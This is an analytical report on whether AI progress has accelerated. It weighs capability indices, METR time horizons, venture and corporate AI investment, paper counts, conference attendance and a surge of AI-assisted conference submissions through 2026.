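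Three of the four measures accelerated: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and ECI. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level than non-reasoning models and then improved about two to three times as fast.

A jump of this kind could explain why the December analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The analysis fitted connected lines, which cannot include a jump, so the faster line has to start early to reach the later scores. With the slopes found in December, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the fitted break back to April. Epoch AI cautions that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer around the same time, so the effect of reasoning cannot be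 isolated from the data.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models in this benchmark have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

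Several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as the separate lines. The December data show why. The parabola and the broken line give almost the same forecasts for the period after the last model, Gemini 3 Pro:

| Time after November 2025 | Broken line, ECI | Parabola, ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 162.1 | 162.4 |
| 1 year | 169.8 | 171.5 |
| 2 years | 185.2 | 191.8 |

Individual models typically score about 3 points above or below the broken line. A six-month forecast therefore cannot distinguish the two trends, and even a one-year forecast would do so only with difficulty. Steeper curves can also fit well if they begin to rise sharply only after the data end. Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

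### The pace in late 2026

By November 2026, Epoch AI had about two years of results for reasoning models. It reports that the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The linear rise is evidence against a trend that keeps getting steeper, such as the parabola above, on which the pace would have risen from 13 points a year in September 2024 to 19 in November 2026. Training compute grew steadily over the same years, so it does not readily explain the change in 2024.

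Time horizons are also growing faster than their long-run average rate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold growth at the older rate of doubling every 196 days. On a log scale, the new slope is about 1.8 times the old one.

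The tasks have changed too, because the old set had become too easy for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The fast trend applies mainly to work whose results a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

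A second acceleration may also have occurred in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's linear trend covers the leading models from all developers, so faster progress at one company might not change it.

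### The objection about units

All these results compare the sizes of different improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no natural unit that would make such comparisons meaningful. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether 10 ECI points represent the same improvement at 110 as at 140.

In ECI, the sigmoid determines how much each rise in a benchmark score counts. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is by assumption one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% in place of the sigmoid, and the predictions were about equally good. Lewis accepts that this particular choice makes little difference to the overall picture. More seriously, as with ImageNet's error rates, stretching part of the scale can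 create or remove a bend without changing the order of the models.

Time horizons do have a unit, but hours may not measure capability either. Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. This increase is larger than all previous progress combined when measured in minutes, but is 1.3 doublings on a log scale.

Lewis also proposes that a change in the mix of benchmarks could explain the bend in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. ECI's formula allows slopes to differ but assumes a single kind of capability. If the mix of tests shifts towards what the newest models do best, the formula will count part of that shift as faster general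 progress.

METR's older task set is similarly divided. The easiest quarter is mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. Small improvements matter more when a task has many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. Models began to improve faster on METR's tasks at about the point where they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. A constant rate of improvement could therefore look like an acceleration in both measures, in which case their agreement would not independently confirm one. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a division, showed no acceleration.

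### How much of the acceleration survives

Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may distinguish better between models, in which case ECI's formula would correct for the difference. Old benchmarks may also appear to have shallow slopes because recent models score close to 100% on them.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the scale's units. OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137 on ECI, while the reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142. Stretching the scale cannot reverse their order, but using a different mix of benchmarks could. The comparison therefore supports a real advance on the kinds of tasks that ECI includes, but not necessarily on others.

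Time horizons are best treated as measurements of task length, not of intelligence. Their growth rate is then meaningful in its own right, and it appears fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the choice of success rate has little effect on the trend.

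These replies support the claim that models have probably improved faster since 2024 at mathematics and software tasks with checkable answers, but not the claim that AI has accelerated in general. The size of the change also depends on the scale used to measure it. A stronger test would use the same set of benchmarks throughout, for example by recalculating ECI with only those published before 2024. Lewis did not try this, and warns that so little data would remain that noise might hide even a real acceleration.

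## Venture funding and corporate spending on AI

Increased investment is an obvious possible explanation for the faster growth in training compute around 2010. Investment records go back further than composite capability scores, but few organisations counted AI companies separately before the 2010s, so most published AI investment totals begin at or after the supposed break.

### The available series

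The longest series comes from the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics led from Stanford University. Its first edition, the AI Index (2017), tracked venture capital (money invested in young private companies in return for shares) for US AI start-ups. The AI Index (2018) plotted this series from 1995 to 2017. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) reported worldwide funding for AI start-ups, starting in 2010.

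Stanford HAI, which now publishes the index, uses a broader measure called corporate investment, the sum of private funding, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separately counts venture capital for AI companies. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence* (2021) covers 2012 to 2020, and *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* updates it.

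| Series | First year | What it includes | Data from | Can it be tested at 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2017 and 2018 editions | 1995 | Venture capital for US AI start-ups | VentureSource, Crunchbase | In principle |
| AI Index, 2019 edition | 2010 | Funding for AI start-ups worldwide that raised over $400,000 | CapIQ, Crunchbase, Quid | No |
| OECD | 2012 | Venture capital for AI companies worldwide | Preqin | No |
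| Stanford HAI | 2013 | Corporate investment in AI worldwide | Quid | No |
| Large technology companies | Varies | All capital spending and all R&D | Company accounts | Yes, but AI is not separate |

The two series that go back far enough to test for a break around 2010 both have serious limitations. The 2018 edition of the AI Index prints only charts because the underlying data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot test them for a breakpoint. Technology companies publish their total R&D and capital spending every year, but those totals include warehouses, offices and products unrelated to AI. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026) describes an index set to 100 at the end of 2011. That index starts too late to test for a break around 2010, and it is a running total, which would blur any change in slope.

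The table below gives growth rates calculated from the first and last values of each period. The figures for US start-ups before 2013 are estimates, explained below.

| Series | Period | Change | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI start-ups | 2000–2013 | About $0.55bn to $1.1bn | 5% | 0.02 |
| US AI start-ups | 2013–2017 | 4.5-fold | 46% | 0.16 |
| AI start-ups worldwide | 2010–2018 | $1.3bn to $40.4bn | 54% | 0.19 |
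| OECD venture capital | 2012–2025 | $8.3bn to $258.7bn | 30% | 0.11 |
| Corporate investment | 2013–2019 | $14.6bn to $103.3bn | 39% | 0.14 |
| Corporate investment | 2019–2025 | $103.3bn to $581.7bn | 33% | 0.13 |

### A break in US venture funding

In the first edition's series, venture capital for US AI start-ups had grown sixfold since 2000, to about $3.3 billion according to Computerworld. That figure is probably for 2016, the last full year before publication, which would make the 2000 total about $0.55 billion. The 2018 edition reports growth of 46% a year between 2013 and 2017. Working back from 2016 at that rate gives about $1.1 billion in 2013. Funding would then have grown by only 5% a year from 2000 to 2013, about one-ninth of the later rate.

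Much of this contrast comes from the venture market as a whole. Venture funding was unusually high in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, so a comparison that starts there makes growth in the following years look slow. Dividing AI funding by all venture funding removes this effect.

By a rough calculation from published figures, AI's share of US venture funding at least quadrupled between 2000 and 2013. AI funding roughly doubled over that period, while total venture funding fell by more than half. The total reached $99.5 billion in 2018, its highest level since 2000, according to The Durango Herald, so it was at least that high in 2000 and lower in 2017. The AI Index reports that the total grew 2.08-fold between 2013 and 2017, so it cannot have been much above $48 billion in 2013.

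Measured this way, AI's share grew by at least 11% a year before 2013 and by 21% a year from 2013 to 2017. This reduces the ninefold difference in growth rates to at most twofold. The estimate combines figures from different data providers and covers too few dates to show whether the change came in 2005, 2010 or 2013.

Venture capital of all kinds was low in 2010, soon after the financial crisis, so part of the later growth in a series that starts that year is a general recovery.

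### Labels, large deals and revised data

To identify AI start-ups, the AI Index started with 4,477 companies that Crunchbase listed under 14 categories, including machine learning, text analytics and virtual assistants. It found 1,096 of them in a database of venture-backed companies. In a random sample of 109, 62% developed AI systems, while the rest probably just used them. Computerworld also cites a study by the research firm Gartner that found many vendors exaggerated the AI in their products.

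If all of the funding in 2013 but only 62% in 2017 went to real developers of AI, their funding would have grown by 29% a year instead of 46%. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much relabelling could inflate growth. Measuring AI funding as a share of all venture capital does not correct for this, because a relabelled company raises the AI total and leaves the overall total unchanged. A list compiled in 2018 probably also misses AI companies that failed in the 1990s, which would understate early funding and overstate early growth.

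The OECD's 2021 study put AI venture capital in 2012 at about $3 billion, but its latest figure for that year is $8.3 billion. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by an automated search for keywords in their descriptions, and its data provider often adds deals from past years. Unless the OECD's estimates for later years rose by at least the same proportion, growth in the 2010s was slower than the 2021 study suggested.

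Large deals can distort venture funding totals. In the OECD's data for 2025, the median AI deal was worth $5 million, but the five largest together accounted for nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) gives a European example. IT infrastructure appears to take 65% of AI venture capital in 2025, but one entry for a single investor country accounts for most of this, and the share falls to 28% when the calculation uses only the rows for EU member states.

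A handful of huge rounds cannot explain the growth in AI venture funding between 2012 and 2016, because the number of deals also rose. CB Insights, a market research firm, counted 150 deals with AI start-ups in 2012 and 698 in 2016, an increase of 47% a year.

Acquisitions also distort Stanford HAI's totals. They made up $214 billion of the $582 billion invested in 2025, but that money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners and doesn't necessarily fund new research or computing.

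### AI's share of venture capital worldwide

The table combines AI's shares of venture capital from the OECD's latest study with those from its 2021 study, which ITIF (2022), a US think tank, summarises. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the last column gives AI funding per dollar of other venture capital, which has no upper limit.

| Year | AI's share of venture capital | AI funding per dollar of other funding |
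|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3% | $0.03 |
| 2016 | 15% | $0.18 |
| 2020 | 21% | $0.27 |
| 2022 | 30% | $0.43 |
| 2025 | 61% | $1.54 |

Between 2012 and 2020, venture funding for AI grew 25-fold in the OECD's original figures, from about $3 billion to $75 billion. AI's share of all venture capital in those two years implies that the total grew about 3.5-fold. On a log scale, growth in total venture capital accounts for roughly 40% of the growth in AI funding, and AI's rising share accounts for the rest.

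AI's share rose quickly after 2012, but without earlier figures from the same source, we cannot tell whether it was already rising as quickly before then. The OECD has also since revised the 2012 value more visibly than any other. If the total is unchanged, the new dollar figure implies that AI's share in 2012 was nearer 8%, which would make the rise to 2016 much gentler.

AI's share of venture capital can also mislead, because it can rise without growth in AI funding. AI companies received almost the same amount in 2021 ($257 billion) as in 2025 ($259 billion), but their share nearly doubled, from about 32% to 61%, because funding for all other companies fell by more than two-thirds after the pandemic boom.

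The size of that boom is uncertain. In the OECD's data, total venture capital investment peaked at over $800 billion in 2021 and fell to $427 billion in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI dominates global venture capital as 2025 deal value nears record* (2026), using figures from the data firm PitchBook, puts 2025 at $512 billion, close to a record set in 2022. An analyst would need to remove this cycle, but the two data providers disagree about when it peaked and how far investment had fallen by 2025.

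### Whether money or compute moved first

Venture investment seems to have shifted later than compute. *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space* (2019) finds that between 2010 and 2013 early-stage investors increasingly concentrated on consumer businesses with relatively simple technology, which promised quick returns. Funding did not shift towards information technology and data analytics until 2014 or 2015. The paper suggests that advances in AI might be connected with this shift, but does not test this.

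A delay of several years is plausible because the early deep learning systems were cheap. The two GPUs used to train AlexNet cost a few hundred dollars each, so researchers did not need venture capital to start using more compute. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) argues that the field did not anticipate the widespread use of GPUs for deep learning before the 2012 ImageNet result. If so, investors could hardly have funded the change in advance, and the technical success attracted their money afterward.

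Funding is also an unlikely cause of the original break because it grew far less than training compute. Corporate investment in AI grew 25-fold between 2013 and 2021, while training compute for notable models, at its trend rate, grows about 160,000-fold in eight years. Better hardware explains only part of the difference, so developers must also have spent a much larger share of their budgets on training.

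This evidence covers venture capital much better than it covers companies' internal budgets. Google and Microsoft could pay for AI research out of their own revenue, which deal databases would not have recorded. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment by companies and governments in the EU reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the OECD's figure for worldwide AI venture capital that year. Internal budgets may have started to rise before 2012 without appearing in the investment series.

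There are far too few data from the years around 2010 to test statistically which series moved first. Even with recent data, the results are fragile. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* finds that countries with more venture capital in one year have a higher AI hiring index the next, with a p-value of 0.048. The relationship disappears without controls for country and year and does not appear in data by industry.

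By the late 2010s, compute had become too expensive to expand without outside money, so investment and AI progress probably drove each other. Impressive results attracted investment, which paid for larger training runs.

### The surges after 2017 and after ChatGPT

The table compares the later surges in Stanford HAI's annual figures with earlier growth. The last column extends the 2013–2019 trend of 40% growth a year, estimated by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values.

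| Year | Corporate investment in AI, $bn | 2013–2019 trend, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15 | 14 |
| 2016 | 34 | 38 |
| 2017 | 54 | 53 |
| 2019 | 103 | 104 |
| 2020 | 222 | 146 |
| 2021 | 361 | 204 |
| 2022 | 253 | 287 |
| 2023 | 201 | 402 |
| 2024 | 253 | 564 |
| 2025 | 582 | 792 |

The later surges in investment were much larger in dollars than any increase in the early 2010s. The increase in 2025 alone was more than 20 times the total for 2013. Annual growth was also faster, at 59% in 2017, 115% in 2020 and 130% in 2025, compared with 31% to 34% in each year from 2014 to 2016. But investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, and even the record total for 2025 was about a quarter below the earlier trend. Over the whole period, investment swung widely around fairly steady growth, with no lasting increase in the growth rate.

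AI funding per dollar of other venture capital grew by about 53% a year between 2022 and 2025, and by 55% a year between 2012 and 2016. By this measure too, the recent surge is no faster than the earlier one, although the revision to the 2012 figure could change that.

Total AI investment fell in 2023, so ChatGPT's release in November 2022 does not mark a clean break in that series. Within the field, however, venture capital for companies working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, according to OECD data. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* tried to measure ChatGPT's effect on national hiring data with four statistical designs. Three failed a check for differences in trend that existed before the release, and the fourth showed no effect afterwards.

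### Spending in 2026

The surge has continued in the United States. NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, reports $320 billion of venture deals in 2025, 65% of which went to AI. SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026) reports $413 billion in the first half of 2026, of which AI companies received $356 billion, or 86%. Funding for everything else stayed at about $55 billion per half-year, so AI accounts for essentially all the growth.

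Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026), which was 73% of the quarter's $267.2 billion in venture funding (GamesBeat, *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, 2026). Without these five deals, all in AI, AI funding for the first half of the year would fall by more than half. AI's share would still be 74%, higher than in 2025, so the shift towards AI extends well beyond the largest companies.

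Spending on computing is a more direct measure of the money behind AI models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race* cites court testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from $30 million in 2017. That is average growth of 2.3 times a year. Neither company existed in 2010, so their accounts cannot show a break then.

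Much of this spending goes into research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. These figures rely partly on projections that the company gave to investors. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for running models, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion.

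The largest technology companies have greatly increased their capital spending, mostly on data centres that they use themselves or rent to AI developers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies' forecasts for the full year total $720–740 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects about $770 billion for a similar group and finds that quarterly spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

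That growth in spending roughly matches the growth in hardware. If chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending that rises by 84% a year buys about 2.5 times as much computing each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports the same figure for the growth in new AI computing capacity each year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023.

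## Papers, conference attendance and the number of researchers

Company accounts and deal databases do not show how many people work in AI. Published papers and conference attendance give an indirect measure, and both records begin long before 2010, so an analyst can test them for a break in that year. This is impossible for most of the investment series.

### Growth in AI papers

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) counted papers in Scopus, a database of almost 70 million academic publications. Between 1996 and 2017, the number of AI papers published each year grew eightfold, while the number of computer science papers grew sixfold. According to a summary by ICT.Moscow, the 2019 edition found that peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018.

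| Papers | Period | Growth | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1996–2017 | 8-fold | 10% | 0.04 |
| Computer science | 1996–2017 | 6-fold | 9% | 0.04 |
| AI, peer-reviewed | 1998–2018 | Over 4-fold | Over 7% | 0.03 |
| Neural networks | 2010–2014 | 1.1-fold | 3% | 0.01 |
| Neural networks | 2014–2017 | 2.6-fold | 37% | 0.14 |

AI's share of computer science papers rose by only a third in 21 years, or about 1.4% a year. In 2018 AI accounted for 3% of all peer-reviewed journal articles and 9% of conference papers.

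The eightfold total also limits how large a break in 2010 could have been. If the number of AI papers had not grown at all between 1996 and 2010, it would have had to grow by 35% a year, or 0.13 OOM per year, from then until 2017. Even in this extreme case, the change in slope is only about a quarter of the 0.48 found for training compute. If papers had grown by 5% a year before 2010, the change would have been less than 0.07.

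The AI Index published the yearly values behind its chart, so anyone can search them for a break. With 22 annual observations and the usual 15% trimming, the search would cover about 2000 to 2014, with 2010 well inside that range. But the number of Chinese AI papers rose and fell sharply around 2008, and European papers rose slightly between 2008 and 2010. Shoham and colleagues suspect that new government research programmes caused both changes. A temporary rise then would lower the measured growth after 2010 and could make a real acceleration seem to start later than it did.

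Growth had picked up by the end of the decade. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the number of AI journal articles rose by 34.5% between 2019 and 2020, more than three times the long-run average growth rate for AI papers in Scopus.

All these counts depend on what qualifies as an AI paper. The eightfold rise comes from searching Scopus for the term "artificial intelligence". The 2018 edition's breakdown by topic used a broader method from Elsevier, which owns Scopus. Elsevier extracted 20,000 terms from AI textbooks, course outlines, patents and news articles, cut them to 797 by hand, and trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked papers to remove false matches, such as papers about neural networks in biology. The resulting totals were about twice those in the previous year's edition and about half those in a Chinese report that used another database, Web of Science.

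A fourfold disagreement about the size of the field matters for a break test only if it changes over time, which it probably does. A list of terms drawn up in the late 2010s may miss older papers that used different vocabulary, which would exaggerate growth. Scopus also keeps adding older papers, so the count for a given year can depend on when it was made.

Counts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, are less useful here. The AI Index starts its arXiv series in 2010 because the site's category for machine learning within statistics did not exist earlier. Growth on arXiv also partly reflects researchers' growing habit of posting there. The site's managers told the AI Index that participation encourages more participation, so a subject can appear to grow quickly when its researchers have only changed where they publish.

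### What AI researchers study

The evidence that AI research changed direction is much stronger than the evidence that it grew faster. In Scopus, papers on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning made up 28% of AI papers in 2010 and 56% in 2017. If the total number of AI papers grew at its long-run average of 10% a year, it doubled over those seven years. Papers in this category would then have quadrupled, growing by 22% a year, while all other AI papers grew by about 3% a year. The category would account for roughly five-sixths of the added papers.

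Growth in neural network papers sped up later. The number of papers in Elsevier's neural network category grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. The AI Index chose 2014 as the dividing year rather than estimating it, so growth might have picked up in 2013 or 2015. The category is also an imperfect measure of how many papers use neural networks. Elsevier formed it by grouping keywords that tend to occur together, and a paper that applies a deep network to photographs may count only as computer vision.

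Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, put the change earlier. They divided AI research into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that manipulate explicit rules and symbols) and learning. Using data on papers and patents, they found that application-oriented research on learning became more important relative to the other two from 2009 onwards. Learning is a much wider category than deep learning, so the two dates are compatible. Researchers may have moved towards learning from data in general first and towards neural networks a few years later.

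*Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) found that deep learning papers on arXiv had multiplied quickly and spread into new fields. This spread raises the count of AI papers without increasing the total number of researchers, because a physicist or medical researcher who adopts neural networks starts to publish papers that databases label as AI. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range of topics within AI had meanwhile stopped widening, and that research involving companies covered a narrower range than academic research.

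The mix of topics in AI papers is therefore a better place to look for a break in the publication data. An analyst could test for one using the log of the ratio of neural network papers to other AI papers, the same method as for AI's share of venture capital.

### Attendance since the 1980s

The AI Index's attendance series begins in 1984, earlier than reliable Scopus data. The main general conferences then were AAAI, run by the American association for AI, and the international IJCAI. Attendance at each peaked at several thousand people in the mid-1980s, when companies were investing in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Attendance fell when the investment boom ended.

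The later rise took place mainly at other conferences. The AI Index (2019) reports that NeurIPS, which focuses on machine learning and neural networks, expected 13,500 people in 2019. That was 41% more than in 2018 and "over 800%" more than in 2012. An increase of over 800% is more than ninefold, which would put 2012 attendance below 1,500. The previous edition's figures fit better with about 1,700 people in 2012, an eightfold increase.

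| Year | NeurIPS attendance | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1,700 | – |
| 2016 | About 6,000 | 37% |
| 2017 | Over 8,000 | 33% |
| 2018 | About 9,600 | 20% |
| 2019 | 13,500 expected | 41% |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017), which uses NeurIPS's earlier abbreviation. The take-off was under way by 2016, and growth of 37% a year from 2012 suggests it began in the first half of the decade. ICML, the other large machine learning conference, grew even faster than NeurIPS after 2012, while conferences on symbolic reasoning hardly grew.

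AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) calculated that total attendance at six of the largest conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, to 27,396 people, which implies about 7,300 in 2011. The starting year matters because IJCAI then met only every second year, so a series starting in 2012 would have had one fewer conference in its first total.

Conference attendance has boomed, declined and boomed again since 1984, so a test for a single break might place it at the end of the first boom instead of the start of the second. Starting the series in the 1990s would avoid this problem but hide that AI had attracted large crowds before.

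Conference attendance depends on more than the number of researchers. Organisers book venues over a year in advance, so a conference can fill up while demand is still rising, and measured growth then depends on the venue's capacity. Some organisers could give the AI Index only estimates of attendance.

The pandemic caused a larger distortion. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) presents a newer AI Index series for 2010 to 2025 that includes both online and in-person attendees. ICML's attendance jumped in 2021, probably because the conference was virtual that year, as Our World in Data notes. The series counts someone who watches a few talks from home the same as someone who travels to the conference, and online attendance is harder for organisers to measure. The move online would appear in the data as a level shift in 2020 or 2021. Comparisons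 will stay difficult because NeurIPS (2026) is dividing this December's conference between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which could raise total attendance by shortening journeys, even if the field has not grown.

### Counting researchers

Attendance totals count visits, and many researchers go to several conferences a year. Counting the authors of papers comes closer to a headcount. The number of authors is related to the number of papers in this way:

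Distinct authors = papers × average authors per paper ÷ average papers per author

Suppose that the number of papers grows by 10% a year and the average number of authors per paper grows by 3% a year. The number of distinct authors then grows by about 13% a year, provided that each author appears on as many papers as before. If the average author appears on more papers each year, the number of authors grows more slowly.

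Counting authors also requires a rule for who is an AI researcher. Elsevier includes authors if at least 30% of their papers concern AI. When vision or language specialists adopt neural networks, some may cross that threshold without changing jobs. The headcount would then rise around the time deep learning spread, partly because it newly included people who were already working on similar problems.

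Conference proceedings allow a longer series. Audibert and colleagues (2022) traced networks of co-authors and citations at IJCAI, AAAI and NeurIPS from 1969, the year of the first IJCAI, and included leading conferences in related fields such as vision and language. Counting distinct authors in such data would give four decades of observations before 2010. But conferences limit how many papers they accept, so the number of authors depends partly on the organisers' decisions.

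Other workforce indicators start too late to test for a break around 2010. In Shoham and colleagues' data, the number of students in introductory machine learning courses at several leading US universities grew fivefold between 2012 and 2017, or by 38% a year, and enrolment in introductory AI courses grew 3.4-fold. Nearly every university said that these numbers reflected how many places it could offer. Job advertisements that asked for deep learning skills increased 35-fold between 2015 and 2017, but from a very low level. The number of advertisements can also rise because employers cannot fill vacancies.

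The number of new doctorates measures research training more directly, but with a long delay. A student who turned to AI because of the 2012 ImageNet result would typically have graduated in 2017 or later. Even a sudden rush into the field would therefore raise the number gradually, and a break estimated from that series would be dated too late.

Moves between employers can greatly change which organizations do the research, but they do not change the number of researchers. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed) cites a count of 180 academics whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

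### Companies and universities after the 2012 ImageNet result

Ahmed and Wahed studied that change in who does AI research by treating the 2012 ImageNet result as an event and asking how AI conferences would have developed without it. Their data contain 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these are AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI. The other 47, in fields such as software engineering and mobile computing, are the comparison group.

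No single conference in another field makes a good comparison for NeurIPS, so the method constructs one. In simplified form, the model is:

Papers from a group = effect of the event + b × all papers at the conference + λ × f + constants + noise

Here f stands for hidden trends that many conferences share, and λ for how strongly each conference follows them. The method first estimates the hidden trends from the 47 comparison conferences. It then estimates λ for each AI conference from that conference's record before 2012, and projects the record forward to 2019. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual number of papers and this projection.

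| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | 2.2 |
| All firms | +46.6 | 5.9 |
| All firms except the ten largest in technology | +19.9 | 2.3 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | 4.5 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 | 6.7 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 | 5.6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | 5.1 |
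| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | 1.5 |

The increases for technology firms and elite universities are large relative to these groups' averages of 23 and 67 papers per conference across the whole dataset. The increases overlap because a paper counts for every group with at least one author on it. Firms added about 41 papers per conference written with universities but only 8 of their own. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the gains fell to 22 papers for large technology firms and 18 for elite universities, and all the lower-ranked groups of universities had losses.

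The comparison group separates the effect of deep learning from changes shared across computer science after 2012, such as a general increase in corporate research. Ahmed and Wahed also tested the method in cases where it should find no effect. It found none at two software engineering conferences. When they moved the assumed date of the event to 2009, the estimated effect for the years before 2012 was not significant either (p = 0.34). This is some evidence against a break in corporate participation in 2010.

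The design still assumes the date of the event rather than estimating it. The estimated effect on technology firms was small from 2012 to 2014 and much larger from 2016, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019, roughly half of the total excess over the eight years. Because the gap kept widening, the average of 44.5 does not establish a jump in 2012, and the yearly estimates would also fit a start in 2013 or 2014.

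The study also cannot show whether there was a break in the growth of AI research as a whole, because its model controls for the total number of papers at each conference and measures only which organisations wrote them. If deep learning doubled the size of a conference, the control would absorb that growth, and the model would not count it as an effect of the event. The results therefore add only to the evidence of a change in composition.

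The estimates also assume that deep learning did not affect the comparison conferences. But companies that moved researchers into AI may have published less elsewhere, which would inflate the estimates. The lists of firms and universities date from 2018, so they favour organisations that had done well by then. This matters less because the same organisations also publish at the comparison conferences.

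Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence to unequal access to computing power. The timing is consistent with this, since the gap widened as training runs began to use many GPUs. But large technology firms also had private data and could pay much higher salaries, and the comparison with other conferences cannot separate the effects of these advantages.

### AI-written papers

Since about 2025, AI systems have made papers a less reliable measure of how many people do research. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, describes the problem in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The document gives these figures for submissions:

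| Conference | Earlier submissions | Submissions for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | About 800 in each of 2025 and 2026 | 1,200–1,600 forecast |
| SODA (algorithms) | – | 50% more than for 2026 |
| ITCS (theory) | – | 66% more than for 2026 |
| ICLR (deep learning) | 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 |

The document is unclear about whether the 800 refers to each STOC edition or to both together. It must mean each, because the forecast would otherwise imply that submissions would triple or quadruple, a far larger increase than at the two similar conferences. In November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, slightly above the forecast and about twice the previous level, despite a new limit of five submissions per author.

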